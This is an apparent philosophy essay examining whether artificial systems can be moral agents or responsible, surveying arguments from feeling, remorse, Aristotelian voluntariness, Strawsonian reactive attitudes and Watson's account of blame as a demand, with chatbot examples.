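In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that matches a human being molecule for molecule and behaves in the same way, but has no experiences. It cries at sad films without feeling sad. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, imagines creatures that act just as human moral agents do but feel nothing. They give to charity, stand up for the weak and betray their friends, all without empathy, guilt or shame. They could obviously do good and harm, but so can a hurricane. Véliz argues that they could not be moral agents:

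1. Only a being that has felt pleasure and pain understands what it means to cause them.
2. A being that feels nothing cannot value anything.
3. A being that values nothing cannot act for moral reasons.
4. A moral agent must understand harm and be able to act for moral reasons.
5. So a being that feels nothing is not a moral agent.

Suppose a woman asks a moral zombie to get off her foot because it hurts, and the zombie steps back. Véliz doubts that it has responded to her reason, since it has never felt pain. Similarly, a robot might offer to carry someone's heavy shopping, but it would treat her aching arms only as part of an instruction. Its "values" would be items on a list, perhaps each with a numerical weight. When people think about hurting someone, they imagine the result and flinch, and Véliz thinks this both informs and motivates them. She follows David Hume, who held that belief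 cannot motivate action without some passion or desire.

Véliz requires only some experience of pleasure and pain, which can be extended to other cases. A man can sympathise with a woman in labour, and a donor who has never been poor can dread poverty because he has suffered in other ways. This is much less than a widow shares with a new widower, but it is enough to rule out Moor's explicit ethical agent, which makes moral judgments without being conscious. Véliz thinks that anything able to recognise moral problems and respond well to them would have to be sentient, and so would belong with Moor's full agents.

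Some of Véliz's supporting points are dated. In 2021 she wrote that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons, only program it differently. Language models now often change their answers when a user mentions a fact the first answer missed. She also worried that programs would follow crude substitutes for morality, so that one designed to avoid making people cry would need a special exception for vaccinating children. Current models handle that example correctly. Véliz could reply that the user's remark is just one more input and that the model still doesn't care about the child. But her case would then depend entirely on the link between feeling and valuing, because she could no longer support it with the rigidity of older programs.

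Like Johnson, she worries that talk of machine agency will let the people behind the machines escape blame. This is a good reason to be careful about calling a machine responsible, but it does not rule out machine responsibility, because two parties can share responsibility for the same harm.

### Pride, shame and accountability

The philosopher Kenneth Himma also connects moral agency with consciousness, but he starts from accountability. He holds that a moral agent must be able to choose its acts freely and know right from wrong. To know right from wrong, it must have concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible", grasp basic principles, notice the facts that make a principle relevant, and apply the principle correctly in clear cases, such as seeing that the rule against murder forbids setting fire to someone. Himma thinks it reasonable to suppose that all of these conditions presuppose consciousness,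 although none is stated in terms of it.

Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, describe this as the standard view but do not fully accept it. They argue that current systems lack even basic agency because they pursue objectives other people set for them. However, they allow that a future system might have a limited form of moral agency without being conscious. They think only conscious beings can be wronged, so such a system could wrong people but could not be wronged itself.

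Himma adds that praise and punishment are rational responses only to beings that can feel things like pride and shame. This is plausible for punishment, since locking up a robot that doesn't mind being locked up would be only for show, as Véliz also says. But this point is only about accountability, because an act can be wrong even if censuring the agent would be useless.

### Four abilities without feeling

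Semler (2025), one of Véliz's doctoral students, argues against her in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*. He imagines philosophers helping engineers build a robot that can have any ability except phenomenal consciousness, or felt experience. The robot can still have access consciousness, which means that information in one part of the system is available to others, such as memory and reasoning. Semler considers four abilities that moral agency requires and asks which of them the robot would lack.

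Semler begins with action and, like Johnson, holds that mental states must cause an act for it to be intentional. A traveller takes her passport to Zurich because she believes that Switzerland is a country, but this belief doesn't feel like anything. A teacher may want a marker so that she can write on the board, without any feeling of wanting. Semler concludes that mental states can cause action without being felt. But the teacher wants the marker for a further purpose, such as sharing what she knows, and she presumably cares about that. Semler replies that this further desire may also be unfelt. However, her examples all involve people who have feelings, and their unfelt desires may depend on felt ones. The examples therefore don't refute Véliz's second premise, that a being without feelings values nothing, though nobody has proved that premise.

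The next ability is having moral concepts. Nobody needs a special feeling to understand equality, but pain is a harder case. Semler distinguishes knowing how pain feels from having the concept we use when we say that somebody else is in pain. With only that concept, the robot could know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain affects what people do. She thinks this is enough to know one's obligations. Raffaele Rodogno had compared a being without moral emotions to a blind woman with a device that identifies colours, who could use the word "red" accurately but would miss the connection between colours and moods. Semler answers that the blind woman can learn that blue calms people, and even why, and that it would be odd to say she has no concept of red. Evidence about language models supports Semler here, since they apply "cruel" well to written cases and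 probably feel nothing.

The third ability, responsiveness to moral reasons, has three parts. Suppose a man would injure a bystander if he took the short route home, but nobody if he took a longer one. He must notice the bystander, count the injury against the short route, and choose accordingly, so that he would have chosen differently if the bystander had not been there. A robot without feelings could in principle do all of this. Véliz objects that an agent must feel the pull of a reason. Semler replies that people often decide without feeling any pull, and that feelings can pull the wrong way. A nurse at the end of a double shift surely responds to a moral reason when she brings a rude patient his medicine because he needs it, even if she feels nothing but irritation towards him.

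The last ability is moral understanding. Semler borrows an account from the philosopher Alison Hills. On this account, someone understands why an act is wrong if she can follow an explanation, give one in her own words, infer the verdict from the reasons, and infer the reasons from the verdict. She must also be able to make both kinds of inference in similar new cases. Feeling is not one of the requirements. Semler then argues that people exaggerate what they learn from their own feelings. Someone does not understand depression just because she has been sad, and a depressed friend might resent her for claiming that she does. People also understand why it would be wrong to make an octopus suffer, even though they cannot imagine what it is like to be one.

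The octopus is a weaker example than it looks, because we know from our own case what suffering is, even if we have no idea what it is like to have eight arms. A being that had never suffered would have to take it on trust that suffering is bad. Semler admits that the people in her examples all have feelings, that no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness, and that her claim is therefore partly speculative. She asks her opponents to explain why knowing that pain is bad isn't enough, and why having felt some pain should help anyone understand morality more broadly.

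People born unable to feel bodily pain provide a partial test of whether moral responsibility requires feeling. Nobody excuses a man with this condition for breaking his neighbour's arm on the ground that his own arm has never hurt. So a person can be responsible for a kind of harm he has never felt, as Véliz accepts. But this man has felt fear, disappointment and probably humiliation, and may have learned from them what it is for something to be bad for someone. A full test would require a person who had never felt anything, and there is no such person.

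The two philosophers also disagree about motivation. Semler points out that people sometimes help others without expecting to feel better for it, and that Kantians think reason can move us without any feeling. She suggests that an agent without feelings might want others to do well even more than it wanted things for itself, because it would get no pleasure from satisfying its own desires. So a lack of feeling need not make an agent selfish, provided it can have desires. In her thesis, Semler denies that existing AI systems have beliefs, desires or intentions. She and Véliz therefore agree that today's machines are not moral agents, but Semler does not think they need consciousness to become moral agents.

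### What psychopaths show

Psychopaths are the closest human example of moral knowledge without moral feeling. They are persistently callous and often manipulative, and they show little or no remorse, but many are intelligent and can say what other people consider wrong. If they are not responsible for what they do, knowing the rules may not be enough for moral responsibility, but if they are, moral emotions may matter less than Véliz thinks.

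Véliz cites Neil Levy, who argues that psychopaths do not respond to moral reasons as moral reasons and are not to blame for being that way, so we should not regard them as full moral agents. Michael McKenna also thinks that they lack moral understanding and are not morally responsible. Semler suggests that psychopaths may instead understand morality and choose to ignore it, in which case they are simply bad moral agents. Semler adds that they may have wider problems governing themselves rationally, which could excuse them even if their lack of empathy does not.

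Part of this disagreement is about the facts. In 1995, the psychologist James Blair reported that psychopaths in British secure hospitals failed to distinguish moral rules, such as the rule against hitting people, from conventions that an authority could change, such as a dress code. In 2012, Eyal Aharoni and colleagues gave 109 American prisoners a similar test, designed to make it harder to give answers they thought would impress. The prisoners' overall psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did. The later result weakens the claim that psychopaths cannot tell what is morally wrong, although someone can sort rules correctly and still see no reason to follow them.

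The rest of the disagreement is partly about what responsibility means. Suppose a psychopath cheats a widow out of her savings and laughs about it. The fraud is attributable to him because it expresses his greed and contempt. He can also explain why he did it. He is less clearly accountable, because he may hear the widow's complaint only as a threat to call the police. Philosophers who disagree about whether he is responsible may therefore have different kinds of responsibility in mind.

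Philosophers also disagree about which kind of empathy matters. Elisa Aaltola distinguishes cognitive empathy, working out what someone else feels, from affective empathy, feeling something of it oneself. She argues that moral agency depends on affective empathy, because psychopaths have good cognitive empathy but poor affective empathy, whereas autistic people tend to show the reverse. Jeanette Kennett had earlier used autism to argue that moral agency does not require empathy at all. Both arguments generalise about autistic people, who vary greatly. Semler replies to Aaltola that an agent with only cognitive empathy could still take everyone's feelings into account when deciding what to do.

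Psychopaths are an imperfect guide to machines because they can feel pleasure and pain. Véliz accepts this and says that sentience is necessary for moral agency but may not be sufficient. She suggests that psychopaths may be less sentient than others, citing 2016 research by Brislin and colleagues which found that more callous people tend to tolerate more pain. But even if psychopaths feel less, they cannot show how something that feels nothing would behave. A psychopath who robs someone enjoys the money, whereas a machine that felt nothing would enjoy nothing and so would lack the psychopath's usual motive for ignoring other people's suffering.

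### Adam, Brian and Charles

Under the argument from feeling, a newly built machine might count as a moral agent as soon as it could suffer. In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) would require more. He draws on the philosopher Raimond Gaita's view that ethics is personal in a way that science is not, and illustrates the difference with three people who need advice.

Adam has to decide how doctors should treat his father, Zack, who is in a coma after a car accident. If they do everything they can, Zack will probably live for another ten years in reduced health. If they don't, he will probably die, and his organs could save three people. Zack is a philosopher who has spent his career arguing for the greatest good of the greatest number, but in private he has often put his family first. Adam loves him and cannot decide. A friend tells him about an app, trained on ethics journals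 and interviews with ethicists, that predicts very accurately what a panel of experts would advise. Adam installs it, does what it suggests and sleeps well.

Brian uses an app that an accountant recommends to work out what it would cost to pay off a mortgage. Charles's car is making a funny noise, so he takes it to a garage that a friend trusts and follows the engineer's advice. Sparrow sees nothing shallow in what either man does. If the advice turns out to be wrong, each can tell himself that he made a sensible choice. But if Adam comes to think that his father should have lived, he will feel remorse for his own decision, and knowing that the app was the best available will not console him.

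Sparrow concludes that moral problems belong to particular people. Anyone competent could do Brian's sum for him, but nobody else can make Adam's decision. Adam can still choose wrongly, because approving of a choice does not make it right. But how he reaches his decision matters in a way that it would not in arithmetic. If an accountant gets a sum wrong because she is tired, her tiredness explains the mistake but is not part of it. For Gaita, shallow or sentimental thinking about a father's death is itself a way of being wrong, as well as a cause of wrong answers.

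Adam's behaviour seems foolish, but perhaps not because he used an app. He would have been just as shallow if he had telephoned an admired uncle, followed the uncle's instructions and gone happily to bed. The case shows that Adam remains responsible for acting on advice, whoever gives it, as Sparrow himself says. It doesn't show that the app's advice was bad, or that a machine could not face a moral decision of its own.

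In *On the Possibility of Moral Machines*, Gogoshin (2023) supports this diagnosis by changing the story. Hal is an AI system that has been with Adam so long that it knows him better than anyone and can predict most of his choices. Adam, who knew his father best, is distressed and running out of time, and he has considered tossing a coin. After some thought he accepts Hal's help, aware that he will have to live with the outcome. Gogoshin thinks that this Adam does not deserve criticism and that the responsibility remains his.

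The new Adam fares better mainly because he has thought about what he is doing. Hal's ability to predict him is a more doubtful advantage. If Adam usually avoids painful decisions, Hal might accurately predict that he will leave this one to the doctors, but that prediction is no guide to what he should do. Gogoshin concedes that Hal can at best help Adam decide in line with his own values, and that a good adviser should also be able to point out considerations he has missed.

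### The life behind the advice

Sparrow believes that even if Adam thinks for himself, a machine could not give him the most valuable kind of advice. A person's moral authority depends on their character, how seriously they speak and what they have lived through. A remark that would be profound from an admirable person may be banal when printed on a tea towel. If a woman who ended her own father's treatment ten years ago tells Adam that he will go on wondering whatever he decides, her words have a weight they would lack if a student repeated them from a textbook.

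According to Sparrow, a machine has no life that could give its words weight, and it lacks the face and voice by which we tell a wise speaker from a glib one. He concludes that machines can be neither wise nor foolish and can advise us only as books do. He also rejects the idea of training a machine on a body of ethical truths, because he thinks that neither such a body nor ethical expertise exists.

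Sparrow is right that some advice depends on who gives it. If a chatbot told Adam that it remembered losing its own father, it would be lying or, if it cannot lie, saying something false. But other advice can be useful whatever its source. Sparrow accepts that anyone can explain a theory or a new way of looking at a dilemma, though he thinks such advice often fails to move people. A chatbot might ask Adam whether he is trying to honour what his father wrote or how his father lived, which is a good question even if it doesn't come from anyone's experience. Gogoshin similarly points out that someone who reads the message on the tea towel might think it over and decide to live by it.

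Moral authority is also not a condition of agency or responsibility. A first-year doctor who has never lost anyone close to her may have nothing wise to tell Adam about grief, but she is still responsible if she carelessly switches off the wrong patient's ventilator. So even if a machine lacked all moral authority, that would not settle whether it is a moral agent. Semler accepts that a moral agent without consciousness could not fill certain roles in the moral community, presumably including comforting a bereaved son from experience.

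### Remorse and the human face

Sparrow's argument about remorse bears more directly on responsibility. He thinks machines cannot act ethically because their decisions would not be decisions *for them* in the way that Adam's is for Adam. A decision could be a machine's own in this way only if it made sense to say that the machine felt remorse. We would have to be able to imagine guilt ruining its life or forgiveness changing it, and to pity it for having become a wrongdoer. Sparrow connects this with his earlier argument, in a 2007 paper on autonomous weapons, that machines cannot be held responsible.

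He then makes a striking claim about bodies. Only creatures whose bodies and faces are about as expressive as ours, he says, can justifiably be credited with remorse. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. We can judge remorse to be real only where we can also make sense of its being false.
2. With other people, we usually see what they feel in their faces and bodies and do not have to infer it.
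3. However much output a machine produces, we can still doubt whether it matches anything inside.
4. This doubt undermines the distinction between real and false remorse in a machine, and so any attribution of remorse to it.

Sparrow adds that a machine could overcome the doubt only if it had an expressive body and shared our daily lives. He suspects it would then be unclear whether it was a machine at all.

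An individual does not need an expressive face to convey remorse. Some people are born with paralysed faces, and others can communicate only by blinking after a stroke. If a man spelled out, one letter at a time, that he could not forgive himself for abandoning his children, it would be cruel to doubt him merely because his face did not move. Sparrow could reply that we understand this man because he belongs to a kind of creature that normally shows remorse, and because we learned what remorse is from more expressive people. This reply is reasonable, but it relies on the man's history and his likeness to us rather than on his face.

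An expressive face is not sufficient evidence of remorse. Many owners say their dogs look guilty after stealing food. In 2009, Alexandra Horowitz found that the look depended on whether the owner scolded the dog, not on whether the dog had disobeyed. A company could build a robot whose face crumpled whenever a customer complained, but its expression would tell us little about whether the robot was sorry.

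When we doubt a friend's remorse, we usually watch what he does over the following months. He may confess to something he could have hidden, pay for the damage without being asked, or give up the habit that caused it. A machine without a face could act in the same ways, but its conduct would be weaker evidence of remorse than a friend's, as its apologies are. Sparrow is right that output alone may never settle whether a machine feels remorse. Researchers can also study its internal workings, which we rarely do with a friend, but nobody yet knows what findings would establish that it does.

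The last step of his argument is the least convincing. Nobody will ever find out whether a particular Roman general was truly sorry for burning a village, but it makes sense to wonder, because he either was or he wasn't. Similarly, being unable to tell whether a machine feels remorse would give us a reason not to claim that it does, but the question would still be meaningful.

Gogoshin asks whether a moral agent needs remorse. In people, anticipating guilt discourages wrongdoing, and remorse afterwards helps them reform. We also tend to trust people only if we think they can feel remorse. But another kind of being might notice what matters morally and be motivated by it without needing remorse. Most human wrongdoing comes from selfishness, impulsiveness, inattention or weakness of will, and a machine might be less prone to these. Gogoshin sees no reason to rule out systems like Hal as future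 moral agents if they can follow their own ethical advice.

This is a fair challenge to the claim that *agency* requires remorse, although following one's own advice is too weak a test, since a drug pump that never exceeds its limit is also consistent. It is a weaker challenge to the claim that *accountability* requires remorse. Even if a system corrected its own program after an overdose, the patient's family might still want whoever was responsible to be sorry, and the system might be unable to feel sorry.

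### Actions that begin in the agent

Sison and Redín (2021), in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*, go further than Véliz or Sparrow by tying moral agency exclusively to human life. They start from Aristotle's account, in which an act is voluntary if it originates in the agent and the agent knows the particulars of what he is doing. People deserve praise and blame for voluntary acts, which are judged by what the agent does, the intention behind it and the circumstances. According to Sison and Redín, machines cannot act voluntarily because their power and goals come from outside. A machine can find the best means to an end, but it has no will and does not understand or choose the end.

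Sison and Redín also use Aristotle's distinction between action (*praxis*) and production (*poiesis*). The purpose of making a chair is to have the chair, which is no worse if a machine made it. The value of a generous act depends partly on the agent, so a gift made for publicity is a different act from one made out of kindness, even if the sums are equal. Sison and Redín think machines only produce things. This may explain why a widow who treasured a letter of condolence would feel cheated on learning that her friend had a chatbot write it. The letter is still as well written, but she had valued it as something her friend did.

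On this view, people remain responsible for what their machines do. Someone who ignores the instructions and climbs into the back seat of a self-driving car on a busy motorway does not want it to crash. If it does, the crash is still indirectly voluntary, because he voluntarily did what led to it. If he had stayed in the driver's seat and taken care, the fault might lie with the designers. This is a sensible way to assign responsibility, and someone who thinks machines can be moral agents might accept most of it.

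The claim that machines' goals come from outside is less decisive than it sounds, because people also get many of their values from their parents. Gogoshin points out that philosophers have long asked how a person's values can be her own, and often answer that she acts on values she endorses after reflection. If that is enough for a person, Sison and Redín need to explain why no machine could do it. They say that a machine cannot depart from its algorithm, but a language model's algorithm does not list permitted answers, and a person cannot depart from the workings of her brain either.

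Sison and Redín's deeper answer is that living things have a soul, meaning an inner principle of movement. A single-celled animal looks for food without anyone telling it to, and human beings direct themselves towards a good life as a whole. Sison and Redín admit that nobody can verify the soul empirically. The contrast with machines still has some merit, because things can go well or badly for the animal, whereas it is hard to see how they could for a robot vacuum cleaner. But things can go badly for a plant too, so this point is about being alive, and they need the further claim that only human beings have reason and free will.

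### Whether the experience must be human

These arguments concern different things, and most of them do not require an agent's experience to be human.

| Claim | What it concerns | Who could meet the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding harm requires having felt something (Véliz) | Agency and responsibility | Any being that feels pleasure and pain |
| Praise and censure make sense only for beings capable of pride and shame (Himma) | Responsibility | Any being with feelings of that sort |
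| Nobody can hand over a moral decision (Sparrow) | Responsibility of the person taking advice | Not a requirement on the adviser |
| The weight of advice depends on the life behind it (Sparrow) | Advice | Any being that has lived through something relevant |
| Remorse requires an expressive body and face (Sparrow) | Agency and responsibility | Any being about as expressive as a human |
| Voluntary action belongs to human life (Sison and Redín) | Agency and responsibility | Human beings only |

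Semler begins her thesis with TJ, an extraterrestrial who can help to test the last two claims. TJ speaks English and gets on with people, but has a body nothing like ours and inner workings that scientists do not yet understand. Suppose TJ lives in a town for twenty years, makes friends and keeps promises. One day TJ forgets to pass on a message, so a neighbour does not reach the hospital before his wife dies. TJ's face cannot move, but TJ tells the neighbour what happened, though nobody would otherwise have found out. TJ then avoids company for months and visits the grave every year.

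It would be hard to deny that TJ is sorry or that the failure was TJ's own. Sison and Redín might reply that TJ is a rational living being and so human in the sense that matters, but then "human" no longer refers to our species. Someone who agrees with Véliz would want to know whether TJ suffers during those months. If scientists established that TJ felt nothing, people would disagree about whether the visits to the grave expressed remorse, much as Véliz and Semler disagree about zombies. Learning that TJ's brain was made of an unfamiliar substance should not change anyone's mind.

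TJ's twenty years in the town also matter. They connect the person who made the promise with the person who visits the grave, and they give the neighbour something to judge the apology by. A chatbot can word an apology better than TJ can, but unless someone has given it a record of the conversation, it may have no information about what it apologised for when it talks to the same neighbour the next day.

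## Blame as a demand addressed to someone who can understand it

If the neighbour tells TJ that his wife might have lived, he wants something from TJ, perhaps an explanation or an apology he can believe. TJ has learned this from twenty years of making promises, and occasionally breaking them, in the same town. Blame belongs to a practice that also includes making excuses, apologising and forgiving. Some philosophers conclude that a being that cannot take part in this practice is the wrong target for blame, however much harm it does. If "shared understanding" means shared practices, the argument against responsible machines depends on whether responsibility requires the kind of knowledge TJ has.

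### Resentment and its excuses

In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), the philosopher P. F. Strawson tried to settle a dispute about determinism, roughly the thesis that earlier causes fix everything people do. Some philosophers held that nobody deserves blame if determinism is true. Others replied that blame would still be justified because it discourages bad behaviour. Strawson thought both sides had forgotten what it is like to deal with other people. If someone treads on your hand by accident while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but the contempt will make you resent him in a way the accident would not. Strawson calls resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and hurt feelings "reactive attitudes", meaning responses to the good will, ill will or indifference that people show in what they do.

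People also feel indignation when someone wrongs a third party, and guilt when they have wronged someone themselves. Strawson thinks these attitudes are connected. He finds it hard to imagine a person who resented every slight to himself but never minded a slight to anyone else. All of these attitudes rest on a demand that people show one another a reasonable degree of goodwill. People make this demand by being prone to resentment, without having to state it.

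Many excuses leave the demand in place. If you learn that the man who stepped on your hand had lost his balance, or had no other way to reach a drowning child, you stop resenting the injury, but you still see him as someone you could resent on another occasion. Other pleas change how you see the person, such as Strawson's examples of "he's only a child" and of someone who lives in a world of delusion. Philosophers usually call these exemptions, because the demand no longer applies to the person, either temporarily or permanently.

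People tend to take what Strawson calls the objective attitude towards someone who is exempt. They think about how to manage, treat, train or avoid him. They may fear or pity him, and may even love him in some ways, but they do not resent him or feel grateful to him. They can fight him and negotiate with him, but can only pretend to quarrel or reason with him. People who take the participant attitude are involved in a relationship with the other person and open to resentment and gratitude. People can also take the objective attitude towards ordinary adults for a while. For example, a teacher may stop arguing with a furious parent and consider how to calm him down. Strawson doubts that anyone could hold this attitude all the time, so he does not expect belief in a theory such as determinism to make people give up resentment.

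A nurse who switches off a faulty drug pump easily takes the objective attitude to it. A chatbot is a less obvious case. If a user points out that its first answer ignored her daughter's asthma, and its second answer takes the asthma into account, she seems to have come closer to reasoning with it than to pretending to. But Strawson notes that much of the good and harm people do one another lies in the attitudes they show, as with good manners and deliberate insults. A chatbot that calls a man's poem worthless may hurt his feelings, but if there is no contempt behind the words, they harm him no more than a bad review generated at random would.

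Strawson's list of exempt people is dated. It includes the "hopeless schizophrenic", though a diagnosis alone does not settle whether someone is responsible. Biopolitical Philosophy's *Strawsonian Responsibility and the Capacities Criterion* (2025) discusses an objection by the philosopher Jules Holroyd, who argues that Strawson's approach is poorly suited to accommodating the standpoints of neurodivergent people because it makes responsibility depend on existing practice. That practice may be prejudiced. Likewise, the fact that few people now treat chatbots as responsible does not show that chatbots should be exempt, and anyone who wants to exempt them has to give a reason.

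### Why a demand needs someone to hear it

Watson (2012), in *La responsabilité et les limites du mal*, the French translation of a 1987 paper, looks for a reason to hold back resentment from some people who show ill will. A small child can be spiteful, and a man with delusions can be hostile. If resentment were just a response to ill will, it would be unclear why anyone should hold it back in these cases. Watson answers that resentment also addresses a demand to somebody, and a demand makes sense only if that person can understand it.

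Watson claims that the most fitting way to express resentment would be to complain to the person and demand something better. He accepts that resentment is not literally a message, since people often keep it to themselves. He also admits that guilt is a harder case for his view, because a demand seems to need two people.

Stephen Darwall developed the idea in *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006). If a man is standing on your foot, you might get him to move by making him feel sorry for you, which gives him the same reason he has to relieve anyone's pain. Or you might tell him to get off because he has no right to be there, which gives him a reason that depends on your authority to make claims on him. Darwall thinks anyone who makes such a demand assumes that the other person can recognise this authority and hold himself to the demand. This also helps explain guilt, since someone who feels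 guilty directs at himself the complaint that others could make. Véliz doubted that a moral zombie could understand why a woman wanted it off her foot, because it had never been in pain. Darwall's account raises a different doubt about whether the zombie could understand that she was entitled to object.

Applied to machines, the argument runs as follows:

1. To blame someone is to address a moral demand to them.
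2. Such a demand makes sense only if its target can understand it as a demand.
3. Understanding it as a demand takes enough common ground for a moral conversation.
4. Artificial systems lack that common ground.
5. So it makes no sense to blame them.

This argument concerns accountability, so it does not rule out holding a machine to standards. Its third premise is also vague, because people can have more or less in common, and moral conversation is possible even when they share very little.

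### Small children and Robert Harris

Children acquire the common ground gradually. Watson points out that a very young child hardly grasps that other people are real. Later she learns that hitting hurts, but not yet that leaving someone out of a game can hurt too. Even when she knows this, she may not know what counts as reasonable consideration for others, or what would justify ignoring it. An angry reproach might well improve her behaviour, but Watson thinks it would still fail as a moral demand, because she could not fully understand what she was being asked for.

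He also observes that most children do what they are told long before they understand why, so obedience is not a test of moral understanding. The same applies to language models, which developers train to give answers that people approve of. The fact that a model never insults anyone does not, by itself, show that it can tell what is wrong with an insult.

Adults start to reproach a child before she understands. Strawson describes the treatment of children as a compromise between the objective and participant attitudes, which shifts towards the participant attitude over the years. Parents tell a four-year-old to say sorry even though she isn't, and in time she comes to mean it. People usually reach full understanding by taking part in the practice of blame, so it cannot be a requirement for taking part. The parents rely on the child changing as a result.

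Robert Harris presents the opposite difficulty. In July 1978 he and his younger brother needed a car for a bank robbery and took one from two sixteen-year-olds, John Mayeski and Michael Baker, who were eating lunch in it. Harris promised not to hurt them. As they walked away he shot them both, and about fifteen minutes later he was eating their hamburgers. He laughed at his brother for feeling sick and suggested it would be funny to pose as policemen and break the news to the parents. On death row, the men in the neighbouring cells planned a party for the day of his execution. He refused interviews and told one of his sisters that he had chosen the road to hell and there was nothing more to say.

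Watson quotes this newspaper account at length because it threatens his own theory. The philosopher Lawrence Stern had suggested that when we blame someone, we normally assume that he shares our principles or could come to share them. Harris evidently did not share them, and talking to him would have been useless. If we could blame only people with whom moral conversation is possible, Harris would be exempt, and anyone could escape blame by becoming wicked enough. Robert H. Wallace counts this among the most damaging problems for Strawson's theory, which seems to limit responsibility to members of the moral community.

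Watson replies that Harris understood the demand and rejected it. Harris meant to convey something by refusing to talk. His understanding sets him apart from a small child, who cannot yet grasp the demand, and his coldness makes people angrier. So a fitting target of blame need not share our values or be willing to discuss them. Blaming Harris may amount to denouncing him without hope of a decent response.

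It is hard to be sure that Watson is right about Harris, since someone incapable of understanding might also laugh and refuse to talk. The best evidence for his view is Harris's past. Harris's father was a violent alcoholic, and his mother came to hate him and once bloodied his nose when he tried to get close to her. At ten he was the most sensitive of nine children, according to another sister, and cried when Bambi's mother died. A man who had once cared about such things probably knew what he was rejecting. Watson does not think that this childhood exempts Harris. But it makes people see him as both a victim and a killer and wonder what they would have become in his place, so they can't give up their indignation or feel it wholeheartedly.

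*Moral responsibility and evil* proposes instead that the killings could be attributable to Harris even if nobody could usefully ask him to answer for them. This seems to better describe people whose understanding really is in doubt, such as the psychopaths whose lack of remorse divides philosophers. But it gives up the claim, which Watson wanted to keep, that blame as a demand fits Harris.

If Watson is right, the common ground required is fairly small. The target of blame has to understand that other people make claims on him and what they would count as a violation, but he does not have to accept those claims. Harman's Martians could meet this condition even if they ignored our complaints, as long as they understood them, although Harman would say that we could not accuse them of acting wrongly. A machine would not need a particular body or upbringing to meet it, but would have to be able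 to understand a reproach, and perhaps to reject one.

### Which kinds of responsibility carry over

In "Artificial Moral Responsibility" (2021), the philosopher Daniel Tigard argues that people can hold machines responsible in some ways but not in others. He relies on recent theories that divide responsibility into several kinds, some with requirements that a machine may be able to meet.

Answerability partly applies to machines. A bank's customer can ask a system why it turned down her loan, challenge the reason it gives and have a person check the decision, though the stated reason may not be what produced the refusal. Accountability also partly applies, since the bank can restrict or withdraw the system even if the system understands nothing. But resentment, and the expectation that the system will accept the reproach and hold itself to it, make sense only if Watson's condition is met.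 Attributability depends on whether the system has lasting commitments that amount to something like a settled character, rather than on whether it can converse.

Someone might object that this argument still gives too much weight to what goes on inside the machine. Coeckelbergh (2009), in *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility*, argues that people decide who is responsible by how others appear to them, not by their inner states. A court that tries a man for murder cannot inspect his will at the moment of the crime, so it reconstructs what happened, imagines the positions of the killer and the victim, and reaches a verdict that society more or less accepts. People likewise treat their dogs as if they had thoughts and a will of their own. Coeckelbergh concludes that if a robot appears sufficiently like a human agent, people are justified in ascribing "virtual" agency and responsibility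 to it, but that only virtual blame and punishment should follow.

This describes ordinary life well, but the court example supports a different conclusion. Coeckelbergh accepts that some reconstructions of a crime are more adequate than others, which is easier to explain if appearances are evidence of something further, as a witness's manner may be evidence of what he believes. By restricting his claim to virtual blame, he also concedes much of what opponents of machine responsibility wanted, because they can accept people treating a robot as if it were to blame, provided nobody thinks it is.

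### Whether a chatbot can be party to a conversation

Two papers from 2026 deny that talking fluently makes a chatbot a participant. Monti's *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* (2026) draws on the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who distinguished talk that aims at mutual understanding from talk that aims only at getting results. Someone engaged in the first kind claims that what she says is true, appropriate and sincere, and she is prepared to defend or withdraw these claims. If a friend tells you that you ought to visit your father, you can ask her why, and she may reconsider what she thinks people owe their parents and decide that you have done enough.

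According to Monti, chatbots are not communicative agents in this sense. They adapt to what users type, but they do not reflect on the norms they act on and change how they act as a result. He thinks they still affect people's moral lives, because people need words to work out what they want and need, and chatbots increasingly supply those words. A wife who always asks a chatbot to phrase her complaints may start to think about her marriage in its vocabulary. Whoever chooses that vocabulary then has power over her, and Monti fears a new form of domination. This danger does not depend on whether chatbots are communicative agents. His claim that they are not is less secure, because a chatbot sometimes does argue that the norm behind a request is mistaken. He would have to show that, even then, it is only adapting to the user.

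Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, locates the difference outside the machine. He uses Robert Brandom's account of language as a practice in which people keep track of one another's commitments. When a colleague tells you that the last train leaves at eleven, she commits herself to that claim. You may rely on it, ask how she knows, and trust her less if you end up stranded. She can do the same with what you tell her. Fenoglio argues that with a language model, only the human side does any of this. The user decides whether an answer is correct and what it is worth, and only people are accountable for what follows. People can assess the model's sentences, but the model makes no commitments by producing them.

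Fenoglio denies that a better model would change this. Experiments suggest that some models can describe their own tendencies and, unreliably, report on their internal states. He thinks this shows only that some of their reports are causally connected to what goes on inside them. On his account, undertaking a commitment means having a position in a practice where others can challenge and penalise you, and where you bear the consequences. He acknowledges that no behaviour could prove that a system has such a position, much as no feat of legal reasoning would by itself make someone a judge.

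The comparison with a judge also reveals a weakness in Fenoglio's argument. A government appoints judges, and it can appoint the wrong people. If people confer standing, they can ask whether they should, and the candidate's abilities are surely relevant to that. Parents give a child more standing as she gets better at explaining herself and keeping her word. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems such standing, so his argument supports only a claim about present arrangements. It shows that a clever answer does not make a chatbot a party to a promise, but it does not rule out that something a chatbot did could give people a reason to treat it as one.

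### When a system takes criticism

The strongest reply on behalf of machines starts from the purpose of blame. A woman asks a chatbot for a funny toast for her brother's fortieth birthday, and the draft includes a joke about his divorce. She replies that this is cruel because his wife left him only last month. The chatbot apologises, explains that the joke would humiliate him in front of his friends, and writes a kinder toast. Later in the conversation, she asks for a caption for an old family photograph of him with his wife, and the chatbot suggests one that spares his feelings.

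It acknowledged the complaint, gave a relevant reason and applied that reason to a new case without a reminder, which is much of what she could ask of a person. Many people would have insisted that it was only a joke. A drug pump or a speed bump can do none of these things, and it would be odd for a theory of blame as communication to give these responses no weight.

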